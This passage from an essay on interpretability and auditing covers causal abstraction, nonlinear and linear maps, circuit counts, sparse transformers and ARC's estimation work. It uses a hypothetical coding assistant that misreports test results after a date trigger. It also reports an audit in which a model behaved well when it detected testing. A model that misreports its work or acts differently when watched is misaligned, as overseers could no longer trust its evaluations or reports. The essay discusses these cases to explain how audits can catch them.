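5. Let the network continue. It outputs (144 − 36)/4 = 27, as the algorithm does.

If the researcher had assigned s to the neuron h₁ and copied that neuron's value instead, the network would have output 56.25. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree, and it is 100 per cent for the map above.

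Nobody knows the right map for a real network in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Feucht and colleagues used to locate addition in Llama, adjusts a map until the network's outputs after interventions match the algorithm's. The map is usually a rotation of the activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be linear.

### A second algorithm for the same network

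We now add a third hidden neuron, h₃ = a, which no later part of the network uses, so the output stays the same. Another algorithm for this task multiplies first, computing p = a × c and q = b × c, and then adds p and q. The network never computes p or q, but a nonlinear map can make it appear to. The three neurons determine a, b and c, so a map can turn them into p, q and c. As long as c isn't zero, dividing p and q by c reverses the map.

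With the same two inputs, the intervention changes p from 3 to 24, so the algorithm outputs 24 + 6 = 30. Undoing the map on (24, 6, 3) gives a = 8, b = 2 and c = 3, so the hidden values are (13, 7, 8) and the network outputs (169 − 49)/4 = 30. The two outputs match for every pair of inputs in which c isn't zero, so the multiply-first algorithm also scores 100 per cent, even though the map does the multiplying that the algorithm attributes to the network.

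### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a perfect map exists for any network and any algorithm that satisfy five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Finite texts satisfy this.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
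4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The fifth assumption limits "any algorithm" to algorithms for the task that the network already performs.

The other assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy the second, if one ignores rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third can fail if a language model's last layer is too narrow for its vocabulary, although this seems rare in practice. The two-neuron network above fails the second assumption because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give the same hidden values. No map can recover a × c from these values, so the example needed a third neuron.

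The proof builds the map one layer at a time, in two stages. Countably many inputs can produce only countably many activations, but there are uncountably many real numbers, so we can choose a map in which each coordinate takes a different value for every activation that occurs. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole input, which is enough to compute any variable in the algorithm.

The second stage deals with interventions. Copying a coordinate from the source into the base usually creates a combination that no ordinary input produces, so the activation it corresponds to is not yet fixed. The algorithm prescribes an output for each combination. By the third assumption, some activation leads to that output, and because the network is continuous, so do all activations close enough to it. The proof assigns each combination a different unused activation from this neighborhood.

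The resulting map is a lookup table of the algorithm's outputs under every possible intervention, much like a dictionary with one entry for each data point. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

### High scores on random weights

Sutter and colleagues repeated distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network as the map. In their first task, a network receives four vectors and must decide whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. A three-layer network learned this almost perfectly. They then tested whether it implemented an algorithm that works out the two equalities separately before comparing them. With linear maps, the algorithm's score dropped sharply in the third layer, which a researcher could take as a sign of where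 the network combines the equalities. With nonlinear maps, the score was close to perfect in every layer. Even for a network with random weights, it was over 80 per cent, while guessing would score about 50 per cent.

The exception was an algorithm that copies the first vector unchanged and makes all the comparisons later. It scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map, apparently because the maps had limited capacity. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on only 1,000 examples, it reached over 99 per cent on those examples, but with 1.28 million it never exceeded 55 per cent.

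The second task uses sentences such as "Ann and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the answer is "Ann". The algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names recur, and uses it to choose between them. Sutter and colleagues tested four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest ever learned the task. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of all four sizes with 100 per cent accuracy.

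Those random models can't do the task, so they don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, and the map must have supplied the ability they lacked. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout the model's training. The scores of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely and came near 100 per cent only once training was complete.

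Sutter and colleagues also trained networks to solve a logical task using one of two possible algorithms, with that algorithm's variables in chosen neurons of the second layer. With linear maps, the algorithm they had trained in scored about 100 per cent in that layer, while the other scored about 75 per cent in one network and 65 per cent in another. With the more powerful nonlinear maps, the difference almost vanished, so the researchers could no longer tell from the scores which algorithm they had trained in.

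### Why mechanisms need a theory of representation

The theorem shows that if any rule for reading a network's representations is allowed, every sufficiently large network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Saying that the network uses algorithm A then adds nothing to saying that it solves the task. Nonlinear representations, such as the onion-like codes in small recurrent networks, therefore seem to favour describing mechanisms only if the rules for reading them are restricted.

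Researchers who prefer algorithms to feature lists must therefore still assume something about how networks store variables. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network uses, but if they allow all maps, they have no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma. It applies to evidence from interchange interventions but not to compact proofs, which don't rely on interventions.

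So far, the linear restriction may have excluded little in large models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. The circles that Engels and colleagues found aren't exceptions, because each lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate. But researchers who search mostly with linear tools would be slow to find exceptions.

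### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the variable is stored linearly, and otherwise a compromise between complexity and accuracy. They point out that researchers never settled the same argument about how complex a probe should be.

Linear maps have problems too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that these maps can combine two directions that are unrelated in the network so that they look like a single variable. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output.

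Their main example is a rule that no competent model follows, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. Suppose one coordinate g is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and has no effect on the verb. A second coordinate n makes the verb plural when it is positive, and equals −0.4 for both subjects because both are singular. A linear map replaces these with their sum and difference:

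| | g | n | g + n | g − n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man (base) | −1 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| The woman (source) | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| The man, with the sum from "the woman" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Copying the sum makes n positive, so the model predicts a plural verb after "the man". In ordinary use g never affects the verb, but the intervention makes gender seem to control it.

The researchers prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever the inputs are separated cleanly enough along the first direction, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, they found a map that made the false gender rule work. The map needed only a rotation followed by a linear adjustment within two dimensions.

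Addition in Llama 3.1 8B is a more worrying case because researchers had seriously proposed the variable involved, the carry. In 38 + 45 = 83, the ones digits make 13, so the usual written method carries a 1. Copying "no carry" from 12 + 31 should change the answer to 73. Rotations couldn't produce this effect reliably, but the slightly more flexible map could.

To see what the map had found, the researchers moved prompts to points across its two-dimensional plane. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by ten along the perpendicular diagonal. For a real variable, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, each group of inputs instead lay in the region that produces its own output. The researchers could also use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which makes no sense for a carry. Feucht and colleagues'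 finding that this model adds using circles is another reason to doubt that it has a separate carrying step.

Restrictions other than linearity have also failed to rule out gerrymandered maps. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes a consistency score but acknowledges that someone could still gerrymander a map to score well on it. It lists three partial safeguards. The map must assign separate groups of low-level variables to separate high-level ones, a further test penalises maps that ignore real causal influences, and some interventions change several variables at once.

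### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

A lookup table should fail on inputs it doesn't contain. The perfect scores on random Pythia models came from tests on new sentences, but the names in those sentences had also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even a complex map could no longer fit the algorithm to the random 410-million-parameter model. A complex map still fitted the algorithm to the trained model perfectly, and a linear map did reasonably well.

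This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to keep nonlinear maps, but it covers only one task and one model size. It also shows that an ordinary train-test split can be too easy a test. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in whatever the map might have memorised.

But generalisation can't rule out every false algorithm. The map that made the small network appear to multiply first is a short formula, and it works for all numbers except c = 0. Parasite features also worked on prompts the researchers held back from training. Both rely on regular patterns, so new inputs don't expose them.

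### Tying the map to what later layers use

In the multiply-first example, the map relied on a neuron that nothing else reads. Restricting maps to what later layers can read would rule out the false algorithm in that example and the false gender rule in the table.

Researchers disagree about such a rule. As *Parasite Features* recounts, Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that an intervention is misleading if it relies on directions that the rest of the network ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that a real variable may lie partly along such directions. The rule can also be too weak. A language model uses gender, for example to choose between "he" and "she", so later layers may well use the gender direction even though it has no bearing on the verb.

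A stricter requirement is that the network must need the variable for the task. To test this for the carry, the researchers removed the two dimensions their map had found. Llama's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. The small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model hardly needs those dimensions to add. The researchers caution that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

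Another way to meet the requirement is to take the map from the network's own weights. Gurnee and colleagues did something close to this for line breaking in Haiku, where the attention heads' matrices align the character count with the line width. A map the network itself applies can't add an ability the network lacks. But someone has to find the relevant weights first, a step that distributed alignment search was meant to avoid.

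### Counting the explanations of one small network

Even very simple maps don't guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is so small that they could search for explanations exhaustively, which they did in two ways.

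In the first, they looked for circuits, here meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

A neuron that adds its two inputs shows how one circuit can have several readings. Its value is 0 if both inputs are false, 1 if one is true and 2 if both are. The neuron computes OR if values of 1 and 2 count as "true", and AND if only 2 does. Nothing in the network determines which values count as "true", and the number of possible readings multiplies with each additional neuron.

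In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched their variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, after excluding those that only extended others. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the test couldn't establish which one the network uses, or where. They had listed 56 algorithms for XOR that would fit a network of this depth, so testing more of them could have found more mappings.

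As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

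Some of these explanations would probably fail if other parts of the network stayed on, as Bushnaq and colleagues' 14-part explanation of a closing bracket did. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once also reduced the number of explanations, though the number stopped falling significantly beyond four gates. Language models learn far more than four tasks, so fewer explanations may fit them, but nobody can count the explanations in a network of that size.

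Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. Méloux and colleagues ask whether it would be reasonable to reject a quite different algorithm because it needs one more neuron. They suggest that uniqueness may not matter for predicting or controlling a network, just as physicists use two formulations of mechanics that give the same predictions. That comparison holds only while the explanations agree. Two algorithms for XOR give the same output on every input but can differ once someone edits an intermediate step, so anyone planning such an edit needs to know which algorithm the network will follow.

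## What an auditor could check in each kind of account

Méloux and colleagues trained their own small network and could search it for every explanation. An auditor has to judge one explanation that someone else chose, usually for a much larger network. The table compares the cases by what each account lists, what it covers, what it leaves unexplained and what an outsider could rerun. The last column assumes access to the weights, which Anthropic has not released for Haiku.

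| Case | Listed | Covered | Left over | An outsider could rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days, years and colours in Llama | Directions, or blocks of directions | One layer's activations on ordinary text | 4 to 15 per cent of the variance | The reconstruction error |
| Line breaking in Haiku | Ten count features, or a curve and its rotations | One behaviour, on texts of controlled width | Changing widths, uncertainty about the count, words of several tokens | Interventions on the six dimensions; inputs such as "@@" |
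| Animals and attributes | 1,000 animals or 50 attributes | The whole activation, with either list | Circuits that use the other list | The arithmetic |
| Small language model split into weight parts | 9,972 parts | 24 weight matrices, on text from the Pile | Δ, and the nonlinear steps between parts | Removals, with a stronger adversary |
| Maximum-finding | Steps of an algorithm | All 16.8 million inputs | Unexplained terms, at their most harmful values | The program that computes the bound |
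| Algorithms matched by free maps | Variables and a map | Pairs of test inputs | Any work that the map does itself | Interventions on unfamiliar inputs |

Only the maximum-finding proofs measure what they leave unexplained in the same unit as their claim. That unit is accuracy, and the unexplained terms appear as accuracy that the proof can't guarantee. The dictionaries leave a share of variance unexplained, and nobody knows how to convert 4 per cent of the variance into a chance that the model will deceive someone. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found versions with lower error, but could not say how low the error needed to be.

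An auditor learns more by trying unfamiliar inputs or, for weight parts, a stronger adversary than by rerunning a test unchanged. For example, repeating an interchange intervention with the developer's own map will just reproduce the developer's score.

### One claim, four accounts

Suppose a coding assistant runs a program's tests and reports the results to a user. Its developer claims that no part of the model that represents deception feeds into these reports. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues hoped to make this kind of claim.

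Suppose also that the claim is false in one rare case, because the model misreports results when it infers that the year is 2030 or later. None of the developer's test texts contain such dates. A talk on *Low probability estimation* uses a similar toy example, in which a model internally infers the current year from its input.

With a list of directions, the developer could pick out every entry that seems related to deception, delete those entries from the activations, and check that the reports stay the same. This is some evidence for the claim, but it depends on the labels. The entry that matters might be labeled "dates in the 2030s", which nobody would count as related to deception. If such dates never occurred in the dictionary's training data, there may be no entry for them, and the relevant activity would be in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

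A list of manifolds would do better if the model places years on a curve. An auditor could steer the activation along the curve past the years in the test data and read the resulting reports. But the curve beyond those years is a guess, and the auditor would have to think of trying the year. The list also doesn't show which computations use the curve.

A weight decomposition gives more direct evidence about whether deception influences the reports. The auditor could remove every part that seems to carry deception to the reports and let an adversary switch other parts on and off. The year 2030 is a problem here too, because a part that the model needs only for such dates could be hidden in Δ. A second route from deception to the reports could also mask the effect of removing the first.

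An algorithm with a bound would support a different claim, that the reports match the test results on at least a certain share of a stated set of inputs. The proof would need only a definition of a correct report, which is feasible when the true results are in a log, and would not have to identify deception. The stated set could include texts dated after 2030, but they might make up only one in 100,000 of it. A guarantee of 99.9 per cent allows errors on one input in 1,000, so the model could be wrong on all of those texts and still meet it.

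### Why a small average remainder is not a bound

Suppose a dictionary leaves one per cent of the activation unexplained on average. It could leave 0.99 per cent on almost every input and the entire activation on one input in 10,000, because that input adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average:

0.9999 × 0.99% + 0.0001 × 100% ≈ 1%.

A model that answers ten million requests a day would receive such an input a thousand times a day. The average alone allows even more failures, since the dictionary could fail completely on one input in a hundred if it reconstructed everything else perfectly.

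The prediction loss can hide failures in the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues' model has a loss of 2.72 with all the weight parts switched on, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The difference of about 0.01 might be spread evenly over the text, or it might come entirely from one token in a thousand with a loss that is higher by 10, meaning the model gives the actual next token a probability about 22,000 times lower.

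A small unexplained part can also have a large effect. If an activation has length 10 and its unexplained part has length 0.3, that part accounts for 0.09 per cent of the squared length. If a later layer multiplies the unexplained part by 50, its length becomes 15, which is longer than the original activation.

To bound the effect, an auditor needs to know the largest remainder on any input in scope and the most that later layers can stretch it. If the largest remainder is 0.3 and each layer at most doubles a vector's length, the effect after ten layers is at most 0.3 × 2¹⁰, or about 307. That bound holds for every such input but is too loose to be useful. Gross and colleagues also got bounds that were too loose, with only four matrices.

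Testing the model directly avoids the remainder, but tests that find no failures can only limit how common failures are likely to be. If a million random tests turn up no failure, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million. That rate would still allow about 3,000 failures over a billion uses, and the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use.

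### The contents of an auditable account

Together, the cases suggest five things an account should contain for a stranger to rely on it, though this list is not an established standard.

1. The scope, meaning the set or distribution of inputs to which the account applies. The maximum-finding proofs cover every input. The weight parts cover texts like those in the Pile.
2. The parts, given as numbers and not only as labels. The labels of Goodfire's 23 rhyme entries gave no hint of rhyme.
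3. The rules by which the parts combine to produce the output. A circle of months suggests rotation, but Llama adds the months as ordinary numbers.
4. A bound on the remainder, in the unit of the claim. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues supply one.
5. A checking procedure that a false account would probably fail. Free maps passed on new sentences with familiar names and failed when the names were new as well.

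A developer could already state the scope of an account of a language model, list the model's parts, and offer some tests. Researchers have worked out how the parts combine only for particular behaviours, such as line breaking. They can put a useful limit on how much an account leaves unexplained only for small networks with a single task.

A useful bound is harder to get for a wide scope, because adding inputs can make the worst case worse. An auditor might therefore prefer a narrow account with a bound to a broad account without one, as long as something else prevents the model from receiving inputs outside the scope.

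### Description length as a common score

An auditor may receive a list of features from one team and an algorithm from another, and need to compare them. One way to put both on the same scale is to add up

(bits needed to write down the account) + (bits needed to correct its errors),

where a lower total is better. This penalises an account that leaves a lot unexplained, and also one that merely memorises the data.

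For addition modulo 113, a table of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits, at 6.8 bits per answer. The rule "(a+b)%113" takes nine characters, or 72 bits. If the network departed from the rule on 50 pairs, each correction would need 13.6 bits to identify the pair and 6.8 for the answer. The rule and its corrections would then total about 1,100 bits, still far fewer than the table. Fel and colleagues used the same kind of score to compare blocks with single directions.

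The total depends on the language of the description. In a programming language without a remainder operator, the author would first have to define one. By a standard theorem, the shortest descriptions of the same object in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. But if the translator takes 2,000 bits and two accounts total 10,000 and 10,500 bits, changing the language could reverse their order.

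Bushnaq's animal example shows why this matters for features. Naming an elephant takes about 10 bits in a language with a word for each of a thousand animals, but 200 bits in a language of fifty attributes if each attribute needs four bits. The attribute language gives the shorter description of a circuit that reads only size.

A good score can also hide a dangerous exception. In the addition example, an exception adds about 20 bits to the description whether it is harmless or disastrous, and 20 bits would go unnoticed in an account millions of bits long. Description length can help choose between accounts, but it can't replace a bound on the remainder.

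The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI safety, has a related score called surprise accounting. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks ARC published in January 2026, an explanation is an estimate of a network's accuracy derived from its weights instead of from examples. The score adds up the bits of surprise from each check of the weights that could have come out differently and from any remaining gap between the estimate and the true accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network during training.

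The smallest worked example is a network with ten parameters that reads two numbers and gives the position of the second largest, which here is the smaller. A cleaned-up version is easy to follow by hand. After reading 3, its two neurons hold (3, 0). After reading 5, they hold ReLU(5 − 3, 3 − 5) = (2, 0). The score for each position is one neuron minus the other, so the scores are 2 and −2 and the network correctly chooses the first number. The trained network only approximates this version and is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs.

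To explain the model's accuracy, the researchers checked the signs and rough sizes of the weights (14 bits), compared pairs of coefficients in four regions of the input space (4 bits), and confirmed that the coefficients in two other regions agree to one part in 2,048 (22 bits). The total, 40 bits, is plausibly about what training had to select for. Like any description length, the total depends on the language used, because someone must decide what counts as one check.

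ARC thinks it more or less understands a 32-parameter network that handles three numbers, but not a 432-parameter network that handles ten with 95.3 per cent accuracy. ARC worked out what five of the larger network's sixteen neurons do. One roughly tracks the largest number before the latest, and another tracks how far the latest number exceeds that. After 2, 7, 4 and 9, the two neurons would hold about 7 and 2. ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate. It still calls its explanation incomplete, partly because it never dealt with the errors in its approximations. In many interpretability papers, readable neurons and a working algorithm would count as success.

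### Networks trained to be readable

A developer could reduce the remainder by training a network with fewer connections to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could exchange information with only a few places in the network.

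"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" uses 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. It describes circuits found by freezing as many components as possible at their average values while keeping the loss on each task low. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. In one sparse model, closing a string with the right quotation mark takes nine connections. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the mark and copies the second neuron's value.

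Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages the output of an open-bracket detector over the text so far. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 in a text of 10 tokens but only 0.04 in one of 50, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also made the sparse model close two brackets where one was right, by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment beforehand. An auditor would want an explanation to predict failures like this on inputs that the usual tests don't contain.

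The evidence for completeness is weaker. Freezing everything else at its average is a lenient test, as the 14-part explanation of a closing bracket showed, and Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require a stricter test. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 32 of which play no part in this task. The bracket circuit is much less isolated. Its six channels have 283 connections, and components that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217.

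*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and looks for the meaning of single weights. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights passed its tests, far more than in dense models such as Pythia. The zeros need no explanation, so a large part of such a network can be explained weight by weight. This helps an auditor list the parts, but the auditor would still need the rules for how they combine.

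The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best systems. They have tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps that translate between the two sets of activations. Changing the type of quotation mark in the sparse model's activations changed the dense model's output. They suggest doing this only for an important subject such as deception. That could suit the claim about test reports, but the sparse model would learn about deception only from the texts chosen for it, and those might not mention 2030.

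### Explanations that only a program reads

The Alignment Research Center doubts that people could understand a full explanation of a large network, and its plan doesn't require them to. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes explanations that are written in a formal language and may be as long and unreadable as the network itself. A program would use the explanation to estimate how often the network does something catastrophic.

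Suppose that an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, that each holds for one input in a million, and that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, but roughly three million are enough to estimate how often each condition holds separately. The 10⁻¹⁸ figure depends on the explanation being right that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, catastrophes would be a trillion times more common.

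ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that every network has an explanation, about as long as the network or shorter, that lets a program do at least as well as random testing. If the program has enough time to run the network N times, its squared error should be no more than 1/N of the variance of the network's output. An explanation could meet this standard if it simply contained the answer, so in the full version the program must answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. The program must also reason from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples, a requirement that ARC has not yet defined formally.

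*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for calculating the average output of a network with random weights without running it on any input. Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and 4, and its two inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their weighted sum has a standard deviation of 5, so the average after the ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. In later layers the values are correlated and no longer exactly normal, so the method also tracks their covariances and higher-order corrections, called cumulants. Tracking more of these makes the estimate more accurate but slower.

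For networks of fixed depth with n neurons per layer and polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that their best method reaches the same small error as sampling in about 1/n of the time. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did. The advantage was larger for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that random testing with N samples is nearly useless for probabilities far below 1/N. With similar computation, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than 1/N to within 30 per cent.

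None of this works yet for trained networks, where training can make a few complicated dependencies very important. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the plan to watch these networks train, detect structure as it forms, and turn it into advice for the estimator. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, objected that nobody knew how to divide an explanation's limited capacity among the things it has to explain. A later reply says the plan has become more concrete and no longer needs this step. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's executive director, gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

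An auditor could check such an estimator by running the network if the event is common enough to observe. But nobody could confirm an estimated probability of 10⁻¹⁸ this way. The auditor would have to trust the method because it had worked on more common events, or ask for a proof, which ARC's estimates don't supply. ARC has launched a public contest, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve its algorithms for random networks.

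### Giving up completeness

Google DeepMind's team concluded that the useful results in its field had come from very incomplete understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* therefore recommends using proxy tasks to measure progress. These are concrete problems whose solution would show progress on a real safety goal. For example, the team had expected a classifier built on a few dictionary features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Nanda, summarises Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". In its post, the team is more cautious and says that ambitious goals might still work with more time.

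Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that completeness was never a sensible goal. A large model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave almost everything out. It will tend to omit the unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. They recommend studying high-level patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules.

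Their point about length applies to explanations for human readers, but less to an account that a program checks or that people consult a piece at a time. The point about unusual cases is much stronger, and the arithmetic of averages supports it. But it counts equally against high-level patterns, which researchers also find from typical examples. A direction for honesty that works on nearly all texts could still fail on the text from 2030.

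Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that a decade of interpretability research has produced almost no returns. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disagrees, citing better image classifiers, state space models and vision transformers that came from such work. These are real gains in performance, but they don't show that anyone can certify a model.

Leo Gao, first author of the sparse-transformer paper, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares behavioural experiments to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead a programmer. A debugger shows the program's state and quickly exposes wrong assumptions. He also expects that understanding why a safety method works will carry over better to future systems.

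Gao admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of explanation quality. He takes this as a reason to continue, since researchers can work towards stricter measures step by step, and he thinks a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model of 2018, is within reach. One commenter replied that no human could hold all the detail of an AI system in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere changes the answer. A better debugger wouldn't solve this problem of the remainder. Gao's case is stronger for finding faults than for proving there are none.

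### What an audit took from a model's internals

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release shows how far practice is from any of these accounts. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at detecting when it was being tested, and it behaved well when it detected a test. Researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponds to this detection and subtracted it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

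The audit made good use of the model's internals without needing an inventory or a description of the mechanism. Nanda concludes that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods. Subtracting the direction only partly removed the awareness, so the 8 per cent is neither a reliable estimate of the true rate nor an upper limit on it. But it was enough to show that the reassuring zero was wrong, since a single fault disproves a claim of safety. Supporting such a claim is harder because an auditor has to cover all the places where a fault could be.

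Researchers cannot make even much simpler predictions about newer models. *Returning to ARC* gives the example of how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model of 2026, solves randomly generated maths problems. Anyone can measure that rate by running the model, but nobody can work it out by analysing how the model works.
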